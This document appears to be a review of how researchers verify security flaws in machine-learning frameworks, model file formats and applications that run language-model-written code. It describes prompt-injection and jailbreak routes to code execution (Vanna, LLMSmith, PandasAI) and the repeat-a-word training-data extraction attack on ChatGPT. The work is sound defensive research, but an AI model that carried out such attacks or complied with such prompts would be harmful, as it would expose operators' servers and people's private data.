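The evidence for code execution in OpenCV is weak. Stevens and colleagues show that the program corrupts memory when it releases an image, and cite cases in which attackers ran code through similar flaws in other image software. Those cases make code execution plausible, but whether it works in OpenCV depends on what lies next to the damaged memory and how much of it the attacker controls.

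In the Malheur demonstration, a corrupted archive could overwrite the table of numbers that Malheur uses to compare programs, including entries for files the attacker had not supplied. But the researchers had switched off address space layout randomisation, a standard defence in which the operating system places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. They acknowledge that with the defence on, an attacker would probably need a second flaw that reveals the addresses. The demonstration therefore shows what the flaw allows once the attacker knows where to write.

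This Malheur bug is still the best support for their complaint that CVEs overlook flaws that corrupt results. People who submit files to Malheur don't have permission to change the analysis of other people's files, so the bug crosses a trust boundary even if it never runs the attacker's code. Malheur's maintainer fixed the bug, but it received no CVE.

The five successful trials show that the fuzzer can repeatedly find images that expose the drawing bug. One use the researchers have in mind is getting past a security camera, but the trials don't show that a person could use the bug to do this. The bug depends on the contents of the JPEG file, which someone standing in front of a camera doesn't write, so an attacker would need a way to submit an image directly.

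Stevens and colleagues also tested a defence that rejects any image the Python Image Library cannot load. Seven of the 3,197 crashing images passed. They report this as 0.0022%, but 7 ÷ 3,197 is 0.0022, or 0.22%. The result is also hard to reconcile with their statement that most of the crashing images are valid, because the library could not load the other 3,190.

Malheur has a bug that converts some numbers to a less precise format. The researchers used steered fuzzing to look for a case where this rounding would put a malicious program in the wrong group. They found none, so they listed the bug as unexploited.

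### Working back to a Python call

Most people use TensorFlow and PyTorch through Python, but C++ routines do most of the arithmetic. Fuzzing these routines directly is faster than going through Python, but a crash found this way does not show that any Python program could cause it.

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a fuzzer that starts from the C++ routine and works back to Python. It runs the framework's own tests, and when a test reaches a routine, it calls that routine repeatedly with altered arguments. C++ code declares the type of each argument, so IvySyn can choose suitable extreme values, such as huge numbers, empty lists and tensors with a dimension of size zero. After a crash, it converts the arguments to Python, looks up which Python function leads to the routine and writes a short program that calls that function.

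One of the flaws was in TensorFlow's EditDistance function, which measures how many changes are needed to turn one sequence into another. The function writes its answers into a table, stored in memory as one long list. To find where an answer goes in the list, it multiplies each table coordinate by a step size and adds the products. In a table with three columns, the entry at row 1, column 2 (counting from zero) is at position 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

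TensorFlow checked that the place came before the end of the table, but not that it was zero or more. Row −4 and column 0 would give place −12, which passes the check, so the function would write its answer 12 places before the start of the table, over whatever the program had stored there. IvySyn triggered the error with very large negative numbers, and TensorFlow's developers fixed it by adding the missing check.

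Christou and colleagues argue that an attacker could use this flaw to take control of the program, but they do not demonstrate it. The attacker has considerable choice over where the function writes but less over what it writes, since the value is always an edit distance. Christou and colleagues also describe a PyTorch flaw that looks more useful to an attacker, because the caller supplies both the position and the 8-byte value. However, the name of the PyTorch function, `_remove_batch_dim`, starts with an underscore, which Python programmers use to mark internal functions, so an outsider may have no way to call it.

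IvySyn tested 1,159 routines, found crashes in 184 and wrote working Python programs for 135 of them in less than three seconds. Of the remaining 49, 37 could not be called directly from Python, and four did not crash in the version of TensorFlow that users download. The work helped developers fix 61 vulnerabilities and led to 39 CVEs.

The researchers then sorted the 135 crashes by cause, using AddressSanitizer for the memory errors:

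| Cause of the crash | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Possible impact |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Failed internal check that stops the program | 56 | 0 | Denial of service |
| Arithmetic error | 4 | 16 | Denial of service |
| Null pointer | 18 | 10 | Denial of service |
| Other illegal read | 6 | 16 | Denial of service, perhaps data leakage |
| Other illegal write | 2 | 3 | Denial of service, perhaps code execution |
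| Memory error on a GPU | 0 | 4 | Unknown, as AddressSanitizer could not analyse it |

Most of these crashes, 104 of 135, could probably do no more than stop the program. Only five involved the kind of write that might lead to code execution. Similarly, 22 of the 39 CVEs were assigned to failed internal checks. The number of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how many ways IvySyn found to take over a machine.

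Christou and colleagues call each Python program a "Proof of Vulnerability" and state that IvySyn does not automate end-to-end exploitation. The programs are what Shakevsky and colleagues call isolated tests. They help maintainers by showing that a Python caller can trigger the flaw, but whoever runs the program already controls the Python process it crashes.

### False alarms

FlashFuzz also tests C++ code, and some of the crashes it found were false alarms. TensorFlow checks some arguments only in Python, so a value that crashes the C++ routine may never reach it in normal use. Qin and colleagues therefore report a bug only if they can reproduce it from Python.

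The researchers sent 47 reports to the two projects. Developers confirmed 41 and rejected four. One was a duplicate, and one was still awaiting a decision. The rejected reports, all about PyTorch, described behaviour that matched the documentation or differences between processors that the developers considered acceptable. The researchers count 42 new bugs, including the undecided one, and developers had fixed eight.

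The high confirmation rate shows that the filtering worked, but it does not mean that developers accepted 41 security vulnerabilities. Fourteen of the 42 bugs were inconsistencies between CPUs and GPUs. For example, one TensorFlow function handled a two-dimensional tensor on a CPU but crashed on a GPU. A company would want to fix that crash even if an attacker could not exploit it.

### Memory errors that don't cause a crash

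AI systems do much of their arithmetic on GPUs, where a program can write outside its memory and still finish normally. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes will miss these errors.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, ran every test under compute-sanitizer, NVIDIA's tool for detecting memory errors on its GPUs. To reach unusual cases without breaking the framework's rules, they described each operation with equations. For a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, the main equation is:

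Output size = (input size + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) ÷ S + 1

P is the width of the border added to the image, K is the size of the filter, D is the spacing between the points the filter samples, and S is the distance it moves at each step. An input size of 128 with P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1 gives an output size of 126. A solver finds values that satisfy the equation. GPU-Fuzz then rules out values already tried, which pushes the solver towards less common combinations.

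GPU-Fuzz found 13 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. Five, all in PyTorch, were memory errors that produced no error message without the sanitizer. Four of these wrote to the wrong memory location, and one read from a wrong location. The paper's conclusion describes most of the 13 as silent memory errors, but its list of bugs supports that description for only five, or six if we include a TensorFlow read that caused a crash later.

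Another PyTorch bug shows how such errors arise. The framework calculates the number of values to process in 64 bits but stores it in 32, which can hold at most about 2.1 billion. A larger number loses its upper bits, so PyTorch divides the work among the GPU's threads incorrectly, and some write outside the memory reserved for the result. Li and colleagues triggered this bug with a step size of 200, whereas ordinary models mostly use one or two.

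In five four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz recorded an average of 26 memory errors per run. Its bug list contains only seven distinct memory errors across all three frameworks, so the average presumably counts some flaws several times.

Li and colleagues argue that a GPU memory error can be as dangerous as one on a CPU. Citing earlier research, they explain that a GPU lets programs overwrite memory that holds instructions, so a write to the wrong place might change the code the GPU runs. They did not try this with any of their 13 bugs. They tested PyTorch 2.3.1, an older version than the 2.7.0 that Qin and colleagues had used the year before. Developers confirmed most of the bugs, but users of a newer version would have to repeat the tests to learn whether that version is affected.

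### CVEs for wrong numbers

Other fuzzers look for wrong results by running the same calculation in two ways. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, present FUEL, in which one language model writes test programs and another studies the results and suggests what to try next. FUEL runs each program directly and then again after the framework's compiler has optimised it. It reports a possible bug if only one version fails, or if the difference between two answers a and b is too large:

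|a − b| > 0.001 + 0.001 × |b|

In one PyTorch example, a program returned −1.7754 when run directly and −2.3608 after compilation. The difference of 0.5854 is about 174 times the permitted difference of 0.0034. Small differences are much harder to interpret, because rounding and changes the compiler makes to the order of calculations can also cause them. Developers rejected five of FUEL's 104 reports because the numbers differed too little. They confirmed 93 as new bugs, and 14 received CVEs.

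Some of those CVEs are for flaws that produce wrong numbers, a type of flaw for which Stevens and colleagues could not get a CVE. Yang and colleagues link the example above to CVE-2025-46148 and trace it to a compiler error involving a function called ReflectionPad3d. But NVD's *CVE-2025-46148 Detail* (2025) describes wrong results from a different function, PairwiseDistance, when PyTorch runs it without the compiler. Anyone who used the published example to check for this CVE would probably be testing for a different flaw.

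Yang and colleagues treat the direct version as the stable baseline, yet according to NVD's description, the direct version gives the wrong answer in this CVE. Comparing two versions can show that they disagree, but a person still has to establish which one is right.

The severity score of 5.3 in OSV's *CVE-2025-46148* (2025) is also odd, because it is based on a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. A wrong distance makes a result incorrect but doesn't reveal secrets, so a small loss of integrity would fit better. The score would be the same, since the CVSS formula gives both losses equal weight. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46152* describes a similar flaw, in which a PyTorch function that shifts the bits of a number sometimes gives the wrong result.

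Neither description mentions an attacker. A wrong distance could matter in a face-comparison system, for example, if someone could choose a photograph that made two different people appear the same. A tester would have to find such a photograph and show that the error changes the system's decision. Until then, the evidence supports calling this a correctness bug that might have security consequences.

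Deng, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs*, tried to measure the harm. They looked for functions that give different answers in different frameworks, then used those differences to attack three models they had converted from one framework to another, reducing the models' accuracy by 2.3% to 3.5%. That loss could matter to a company that relies on the model, but it is much less serious than an attacker choosing a particular wrong answer for a particular person.

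### From a framework to a deployed service

People who use an AI service seldom call framework functions themselves. Deng and colleagues point out that an attacker usually has to supply a specially made model instead, and that it is often hard to tell whether such a model can reach the faulty code. They found 257 bugs in six frameworks, including 177 that caused crashes, but these led to only eight CVEs.

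Suppose a website lets customers upload photographs, shrinks each one to a standard size and labels it with a fixed model. Customers choose the photograph but not the model's step size, so they cannot trigger the GPU error that needs a step size of 200. They cannot reach EditDistance either, unless the website calls it with numbers they supply. A flaw in the code that opens JPEG files is a much greater concern, because customers supply the whole file.

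The result changes if customers can upload their own models, because they can then choose the step size and many other values, which lets them reach far more framework flaws. If the framework is TensorFlow, though, its maintainers' rule that models are programs would apply.

FUEL provides an example of a framework flaw that outsiders may be unable to exploit in a service. CVE-2025-55559 concerns a TensorFlow image-processing layer that works when the program runs directly but fails with an error after compilation. It has a severity score of 7.5, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a denial-of-service flaw that an attacker can trigger through the layer's padding setting. But the model's designer normally chooses that setting, and would probably see the error the first time they ran the compiled model. An outsider could stop someone else's service this way only if the service let them choose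 the setting.

Christou and colleagues give a more realistic example of a target: Watson Discovery, an IBM product that uses TensorFlow. They quote IBM's warning that attackers could exploit a TensorFlow flaw "by sending a specially-crafted request." The warning is useful evidence because IBM knows how its product passes requests to TensorFlow. But the researchers did not send such a request themselves, and a warning about one flaw does not show that the others are reachable.

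To confirm the impact on the photograph website, a tester would upload the harmful file through the ordinary form on a test copy with the same software version, hardware and security settings as the real site. They would then check whether other customers' requests failed. If the website handles each picture in a separate process, the crash may affect only the person who uploaded the file.

A fuzzing run that finds no crashes does not prove that the code is safe. In *Your Fix Is My Exploit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to find unusual values that framework developers had guarded against in one function, then tried those values on other functions. They found 37 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 24 of which were present in versions that earlier fuzzers had tested. One of those fuzzers had spent only 60 seconds on each function.

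## Demonstrations that a flaw runs an attacker's code

The fuzzing studies found memory errors that might let an attacker run code, but the researchers mostly did not go on to prove that an attacker could. To prove code execution, a tester gets the target to carry out an instruction of the tester's choice and then looks for a trace of it. The instruction can be harmless. If a flaw lets an outsider run any Python code they choose, printing a greeting is enough to prove it.

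### Markers, callbacks and delays

Many demonstrations only print a message. In *Deserialization of untrusted data leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024), the security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a model file for TensorFlow Probability, a statistics library. When the library loaded the file, it printed "Injection Successful". A printed message is good evidence on a computer the tester controls, but poor evidence about a remote service, because the tester sees only the text that the service sends back.

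A tester can show that an exploit runs code on the target by having it create a marker file. The tester picks a random file name, checks that no such file exists, runs the exploit and checks again. A tester who cannot read the target's disk can use a callback instead, in which the exploit makes the target contact a server the tester owns. If a firewall blocks outgoing traffic, the tester can use the exploit to make the target pause for 20 seconds, then check that the reply is delayed by that long.

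| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Printed message | The program rejected the file before reaching the instruction | Whether the program merely displayed text from the file |
| New marker file with a random name | A language model invented the result | Whether an ordinary file-saving feature created it |
| Callback containing a random string | A language model invented the result | Whether a web-browsing or link-preview feature sent it |
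| Delay that matches the requested pause | A language model invented the result, if the triager runs the test | Whether the network was slow, unless the triager tries several lengths |

The tester can close most of these gaps by recording which process ran the instruction, under which user account and on which machine. The marker file in SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* contains the output of a system command that reports the account, so it shows that the code ran and with what permissions. As a negative control, the tester repeats the run with only the instruction removed from the input.

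The account an attacker's code runs under limits what the attacker can do next. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attack on MLflow, a program for tracking experiments and storing models. The attacker doesn't have to log in, and the code runs under the server's service account. Depending on how the operator set it up, that account may have access to little besides MLflow's own data or to the whole machine.

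Which machine runs the attacker's code also matters. If a data scientist loads a malicious model on a laptop, the code runs on the laptop, not on the server that stored the model. The attacker may still reach the server, because data scientists often keep its password on their own computers.

### Why loading a model can run code

Python programmers often save objects with a module called pickle. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a pickle file contains a small program for rebuilding the saved object, which Python runs when it loads the file. This program can call functions, because rebuilding some objects requires it. An attacker can therefore write a pickle file that calls a function to run system commands as soon as a victim loads it.

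HiddenLayer's TensorFlow Probability file used a pickle that called Python's print function. That call alone doesn't show whether the library would have blocked a more dangerous function, but HiddenLayer also quotes the library's source code, which passes the data to pickle without any restriction.

Developers have since moved towards safer formats. PyTorch now loads only a model's weights by default, and the safetensors format stores only weights and a block of descriptive metadata. But a program that reads a safe format can still do something unsafe with the contents. Unit 42 found this problem in three libraries:

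| Library | Publisher | Where the attacker puts the instruction | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA | Settings file inside the model archive | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce | Settings file that accompanies the model | July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok | Apple and the Swiss university EPFL | Accompanying settings file, or the metadata of a safetensors file | June 2025 |

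All three libraries pass metadata to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. The metadata names a component, such as a type of network layer, and Hydra creates it with the listed settings. The libraries' developers seem to have overlooked that Hydra accepts the name of any Python function, including `exec`, which runs text as code. Unit 42 named `exec` in the metadata and gave it a line of code that printed "Hello world". In NeMo, the line ran before the library started building the model.

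This greeting is stronger evidence than HiddenLayer's printed message. It went through a function that runs whatever Python code it receives, so an attacker could replace it with almost anything.

Hydra's maintainers responded with a list of forbidden function names, but an attacker can bypass the list by reaching the same functions under other names. NeMo's fix looks up the object a name refers to and checks that the object belongs to an approved library. Both defences block the original exploit, so a tester who tried only that exploit would not discover that Hydra's list can be bypassed.

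The flaw had existed since at least 2020 and could have affected users of the more than 700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that use the NeMo format. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used any of the three flaws.

MLflow has a similar weakness that does not involve pickle. An MLflow model is a folder whose settings file can name a Python module for MLflow to import. HiddenLayer's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026) describes a model folder that contains its own module. MLflow puts the folder first in Python's module search path, and importing the module runs its top-level statements. HiddenLayer's test module printed a message. Code in the module runs with the permissions of the process that loads the model, so an attacker who can publish or alter a shared model can run code on the machine of anyone who loads it.

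### Vulnerability or misuse?

People disagree about whether such demonstrations reveal vulnerabilities or only show that users should not load files from strangers. The second part of JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) argues that code execution from a pickle needs no CVE, because the format allows it by design and there is nothing to fix. TensorFlow's rule that models are programs follows the same reasoning.

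Other researchers do request CVEs for pickles. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory*, a list of the company's findings, includes CVE-2026-3071 in Flair, a language-processing library. Flair called PyTorch's loading function with its weights-only protection switched off. Flair's developers could fix that call, even though pickle worked as designed.

The dispute is sharper when a product advertises protection. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for saving models. Keras has a setting called `safe_mode`, and Skops's developers describe their format as secure. The researchers found six ways to run code when a model is loaded, and all six received CVEs.

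One very simple Keras flaw was that the library ignored `safe_mode`, without warning, when it loaded an older file format. Google's security team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told the researchers that it no longer considered `safe_mode` a security boundary, because "models are code." The researchers then went to the Keras developers, who fixed the flaw. Google assigned it the number CVE-2025-9905.

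Google's security team argues, with good reason, that Python gives a file so many ways to reach dangerous functions that nobody can be sure of blocking them all. But users believed the name of the `safe_mode` setting. Digregorio and colleagues showed two almost identical pieces of Keras code to 53 people who had shared or loaded models. Of these, 44 worried that the model might run arbitrary code with `safe_mode` off, but only eight worried about this with it on.

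The fairest test of whether something counts as a vulnerability is probably what the product led its users to expect. By that test, the `safe_mode` flaw is a vulnerability and an ordinary pickle attack usually isn't. The Unit 42 flaws qualify because, before the reports, nothing had warned users of these libraries to load only trusted files. Two flaws in Watchtower, a Bosch tool that scans models for threats, also qualify because scanning untrusted models is its intended use. HiddenLayer found that Watchtower ran the code inside certain malicious models while scanning them.

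SecureLayer7's MLflow flaw also qualifies. MLflow has a setting that is supposed to block pickles, but its code for loading models from the statistics library statsmodels never checks that setting. A tester has to turn the protection on before running the exploit. Otherwise, the marker file shows only that MLflow loads pickles when its operator allows them. The tester should also try a pickled model from another library and confirm that MLflow blocks it.

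The case for HiddenLayer's MLflow flaw is weaker because the advisory doesn't identify any promise that MLflow broke. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) reproduces the public record, which lists no fixed version and shows that HiddenLayer assigned the CVE itself. A triager therefore can't tell from the CVE whether MLflow's developers agree that this is a vulnerability.

A scanner's label can't establish whether a model file will run an attacker's code. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their exploits to Hugging Face, with its permission. The site labeled two of the Skops exploits "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labeled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

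### Weaker flaws that lead to code execution

Some attacks reach code execution in several steps, and a tester may demonstrate only the first. JFrog found such an attack in TorchScript, PyTorch's format for models that run without Python. A TorchScript model can save a file anywhere the process loading it can write. This worked even with PyTorch's weights-only protection on, though the victim had to give the model some input as well as load it.

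TorchScript can write only pickle files this way. To run code, the attacker has to overwrite a pickle that some program on the machine will load later. JFrog's example shows how a model overwrites files but does not carry out this last step. A tester would have to establish three more things:

- The attacker can predict the location of a suitable pickle.
- The process running the model may overwrite it.
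- Another program later loads it without restrictions.

The second program, which finally runs the code, may use a different account, so the tester has to record its permissions. Until someone demonstrates that the code runs, the evidence supports only the claim that an attacker can overwrite files, which can at least stop a service by destroying its files.

JFrog did show how to complete a chain in another case, CVE-2024-27132. MLflow "recipes" describe the steps for building a model. JFrog put a web script where a recipe should name a column of data. MLflow could not find the column and displayed an error message containing the script. In JupyterLab, a tool for writing and running Python in a web browser, the script could trigger the buttons that add and run new code. JFrog's script used them to run code that created a marker file.

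The recipe attack depends on the victim working in JupyterLab. A recipe already includes Python files for its steps, so an attacker who supplies the whole recipe may be able to run code without the flaw. The attack is more significant if the victim has written or checked those files and takes only the settings from a stranger.

### Applications that run code a language model writes

A language model only produces text, so other software has to run any code it writes, as CyberArk's *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* points out. Testers therefore look for flaws in the connection between the model and that software. NVIDIA, whose red team tests AI products before release, lists running a model's code through functions such as `exec` among the most serious problems it keeps finding.

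Vanna AI is a Python library that lets people ask a database questions in ordinary English. A language model turns each question into a database query, which Vanna runs. If the user wants a chart, the model also writes Python code to draw it, and Vanna runs that too. The first part of JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) describes how the company's researchers worded a question so that the model put their instructions into the chart code, which Vanna then ran. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-5565.

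What an attacker gains depends on how Vanna is set up. A person who uses it in a notebook on their own computer can only attack themselves. If a company puts Vanna behind a public web page, anyone who can ask it a question can run code on the company's server, which is also connected to the company's database. JFrog showed that a question can become running code, but a tester still has to find out who is allowed to ask questions.

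### How many applications fall

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, a system for testing such applications in bulk. LLMSmith gives each application a series of increasingly demanding tests. It first checks that the application works by asking for a simple sum. It then asks for calculations that a model could hardly do without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length value derived from the text). Finally, it tries system commands, a callback to the researchers' server and a script that gives the researchers remote control.

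| Result | Applications, out of 51 |
|---|---:|
| Answered at least two of three hard calculations correctly | 20 |
| Ran system commands | 16 |
| Contacted the researchers' server | 16 |
| Gave the researchers remote control | 14 |
| Allowed full administrator access | 4 |

The researchers manipulated the database queries of one more application, bringing the total to 17 successful attacks. The callbacks are strong evidence that the attacker's code ran, because a model that only writes text cannot contact a server.

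The share of vulnerable applications, 33%, is harder to interpret. Thirteen of the 34 applications where the attack failed were broken, and leaving them out raises the share to 17 of 38, or 45%. But the researchers had looked for applications likely to be vulnerable. They succeeded in 14 of the 24 cases where they could read the source code and see that the application called a risky function, but in only three of the 27 where they didn't have the source code.

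Of the 16 applications that LLMSmith got to run commands, seven did so after a plain request, seven needed a prompt that bypassed the model's restrictions, and two needed a way around limits on the Python code. Testing with plain requests alone would have missed the flaw in nine of them.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) is a later study of agents that combine several tools. It tested 20 open-source applications, including Vanna, and reported 365 flaws in 19 of them. Of the flaws, 121 involved system commands, 79 involved program code, and the rest were other types, such as manipulated database queries.

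ChainFuzzer has better evidence for its 79 program-code cases, where it required a visible effect, than for its 121 system-command cases, where it required only that text from the attacker reach the function that runs commands. That text could still be harmless or malformed when it arrives, so requiring the command to create a marker file would have made the 121 cases more convincing.

ChainFuzzer's results also depend on who writes the prompt. In 135 of these 200 cases, the attacker was the user, so the flaw matters only if the agent runs on someone else's computer. In the other 65, the attack came from outside material such as a web page. But ChainFuzzer first wrote prompts that led the agent through the right tools in the right order, and refined them until they worked five times in a row, so a real victim would have to ask for something similar.

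*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities in language-model applications and the software around them. The collection was built to compare repair methods, so it cannot show what share of applications is vulnerable.

### Invented command output

A language model can describe what a command would print without running it. *Fake (Hallucinated) Remote Code Execution (RCEs) in LLM Applications*, a Cyber Defense Magazine article by Grammarly security researcher Abraham Kang, discusses a report with a convincing screenshot of command output. When Kang tried the same prompt, the output came with warnings that the model could not run commands. The warnings disappeared once he told the model to leave them out, and the person who submitted the report could have done the same before taking the screenshot.

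Kang then asked for a 20-second pause. The answer came back in the usual five or six seconds, so the command had not run. He advises triagers to do this test themselves, because a dishonest reporter can slow the network or fake the source of a callback. He also recommends checking whether the application's code contains a function that could run the command.

Liu and colleagues designed their hard calculations to catch invented answers. The calculations are a useful filter, but four of the 20 applications that passed never ran a system command. A model that is good at arithmetic might also solve two of the three problems without running code. A callback is harder to fake, provided the tester confirms that it didn't come from a browsing feature. The tester can check this by having the code compute the hash of a random string and send the result, since opening a web address would not compute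 the hash.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts

Some products are supposed to run users' code in a sandbox. If a tester's code creates a marker file inside the sandbox, that shows only that the product works as intended. To demonstrate a vulnerability, the tester has to reach something the sandbox should protect, such as another customer's files or the host machine.

Two of the applications in LLMSmith's tests ran Python in the user's own browser, so an attacker could run code only on their own computer. Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran code in a separate container for each task, but other researchers had already escaped the container by overwriting a configuration file (CVE-2023-37273). PandasAI, a data analysis library, had a filter for dangerous Python, which Liu and colleagues bypassed by combining a prompt that manipulated the model with code that reached forbidden functions indirectly.

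Sandboxes can also hide code execution from a tester. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends that sandboxes block outgoing network traffic by default. In such a sandbox, a callback never arrives even if the code ran, so the tester also needs to check for a marker file or a delay.

HiddenLayer's list includes flaws in the coding agents Cursor and Mistral Vibe that let commands run without the approval the user expected to give. People install these agents to run commands on their own computers, so a marker file proves little unless the tester also records that no approval prompt appeared. A good negative control is an ordinary command that should trigger the prompt.

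### Access the attacker would not have

A demonstration can also succeed because the tester started with too much access. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4137* describes temporary folders in MLflow whose permissions are so loose that another user of the same machine could alter the model files inside. A tester logged in as administrator could alter those files with or without the flaw, so the test has to run from an ordinary account with no right to change the victim's files.

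A flaw may be serious even if an attacker needs an account to exploit it. HiddenLayer reports that users with permission to update a data collection in ChromaDB, a database for AI applications, could run code on the server. This attack crosses a trust boundary because changing data is a much smaller privilege than running code.

JFrog's CVE-2024-6507 is a flaw in Deep Lake, another database for AI, which inserted the name of a dataset into a system command without checking it. The impact depends on who enters the name. A developer who enters it could have run the command anyway, but if a website lets visitors enter it, a visitor can run commands on the website's server.

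### Other versions and settings

A single demonstration shows that code ran in one version of the software with one set of settings. HiddenLayer states that the flaw in its MLflow advisory has been present since version 0.0.1, but the advisory doesn't list the releases tested, and its example names only version 3.1.4. The claim may well be right if the faulty code has always been there. To confirm it, a tester would run the same model folder on the oldest release, the newest one and a few in between.

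An exploit's failure on a new version is also weak evidence that the version is safe. Keras 3.9 fixed one of the flaws by accepting only functions from trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then found a function inside Keras that switched `safe_mode` off, and used it to load a second, malicious model. An attacker could still run code on that version, even though the original exploit would have failed.

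A database entry can be misleading in the same way. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* examined LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications, after an entry in the National Vulnerability Database suggested that a patch had fixed one of its code execution flaws. The function meant to clean up the model's code removed only spaces, backticks and the word "python" around it.

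Whether an attack works can depend as much on the software's settings as on its version. Three of the flaws HiddenLayer found in MindsDB, a platform for using AI models with databases, can be exploited only if an administrator has changed how the platform runs uploaded models. Default settings also change. PyTorch's weights-only protection was off by default when JFrog wrote about TorchScript in 2024, but Unit 42 describes it as on by default, so an ordinary pickle attack that worked on an older installation may fail on a newer one.

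Old installations remain common, however. Digregorio and colleagues found that after the release of Keras 3.9, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more often than most newer ones.

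## Tests of whether leaked data is real

A language model can invent secrets as easily as it can invent the output of a command. Asked for a customer's phone number, it may produce one that looks right but belongs to nobody or to an unrelated person. Conventional software rarely has this problem. If a faulty database returns another customer's record, that record is almost certainly real, because databases retrieve stored records rather than generate new ones.

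*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) searched 15,000 pieces of text from ChatGPT for phone numbers, addresses and other personal details. Of the pieces that seemed to contain such details, 85.8% contained real ones, which also appeared in a large collection of web text. ChatGPT may have invented the details in the rest, or the collection may have lacked the pages they came from.

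### Matching output against known text

The most direct way to show that a model has memorised its training data is to find its output in that data. The first researchers to try this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, searched Google by hand and confirmed about 600 memorised passages. Nasr and colleagues automated the search. They combined four public collections of training text into a single nine-terabyte dataset and built a sorted index, so that a computer could look up a passage without reading all of it.

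They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row matched exactly. To choose this length, they looked for chance matches in news articles written after the training text was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no match was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that number. They also ignored repetitive output, such as lists of numbers, which could match by accident.

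With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output belonged to matching passages. The researchers then found that asking it to repeat a single word many times could make it stop repeating it and produce unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. For $200, they obtained more than 10,000 different passages, some containing personal details of dozens of people. They told OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

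The researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, so a match shows only that the passage had appeared on the web. If the model has no web access, training is by far the most likely explanation for a long match. A product that can search the web may have fetched the page instead, so the tester has to turn search off.

Comparing a model's output with public text is also of little use for confidential data. If a company trained a model on private emails, an outsider who extracted one would have no public copy to compare it with. Only the company or the people who wrote the email could confirm that it was real.

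Failing to find a match for an output is weak evidence that the model invented it. Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them on the web, while the automatic search had found only 70.

A simple test can also miss text that a model has memorised. The researchers gave ChatGPT the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens. It did so in only 3.5% of cases, while a related OpenAI model with less training for conversation succeeded in 75%. A vendor who ran only this test on ChatGPT would have wrongly concluded that the model had memorised very little.

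*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) applies similar methods to books. It requires a commercial model to produce a long, nearly exact copy of a text before claiming that the model trained on it. With a few exceptions, it limits this claim to the extracted passages rather than the whole book. This is sensible because a model could have learned a famous passage from a review or another website.

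A good negative control is a book that the model cannot have seen. For Meta's Llama models, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) used a book published in 2025, well after the models' training data ended. A new book can still quote older ones, so if the test extracts a passage from the new book, the tester should check whether the passage is a quotation before concluding that the method is faulty.

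### Planted canaries

Developers who control the training data can plant a secret in it and test whether the model learns it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) turned this test into a measurement. The tester chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, picks the digits at random and adds the resulting sentence, called a canary, to the training data.

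After training, the tester calculates how probable the model considers each of the billion possible sentences and ranks them, starting with the most probable. A canary that the model has not memorised could land anywhere in the ranking, while a memorised one should be near the top. The measure is called exposure:

Exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

With a billion possible canaries, the first term is 29.90. If the planted canary ranks first, the second term is 0 and exposure is 29.90, its maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, the second term is 9.97 and exposure is 19.93.

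If the model had learned nothing about the canary, the chance of the canary ranking high enough for an exposure of at least E would be about 1 in 2^E.

| Rank among a billion | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high without memorisation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 29.90 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.93 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 9.97 | 1 in a thousand |
| 500,000,000 | 1.00 | 1 in 2 |

A typical canary that the model has never seen has an exposure of about 1, so 1 is the better baseline. An exposure of 0 means that the canary ranked last. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, instead describes an exposure of 0 as no memorisation.

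In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first by probability. The runner-up differed by one digit, and the model assigned it about one-fifteenth the probability. But when the model had to continue the sentence, the most probable first digit was 0, not 2. An ordinary user might therefore never see the number, while an attacker with access to the model's probabilities could search for it. Many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities.

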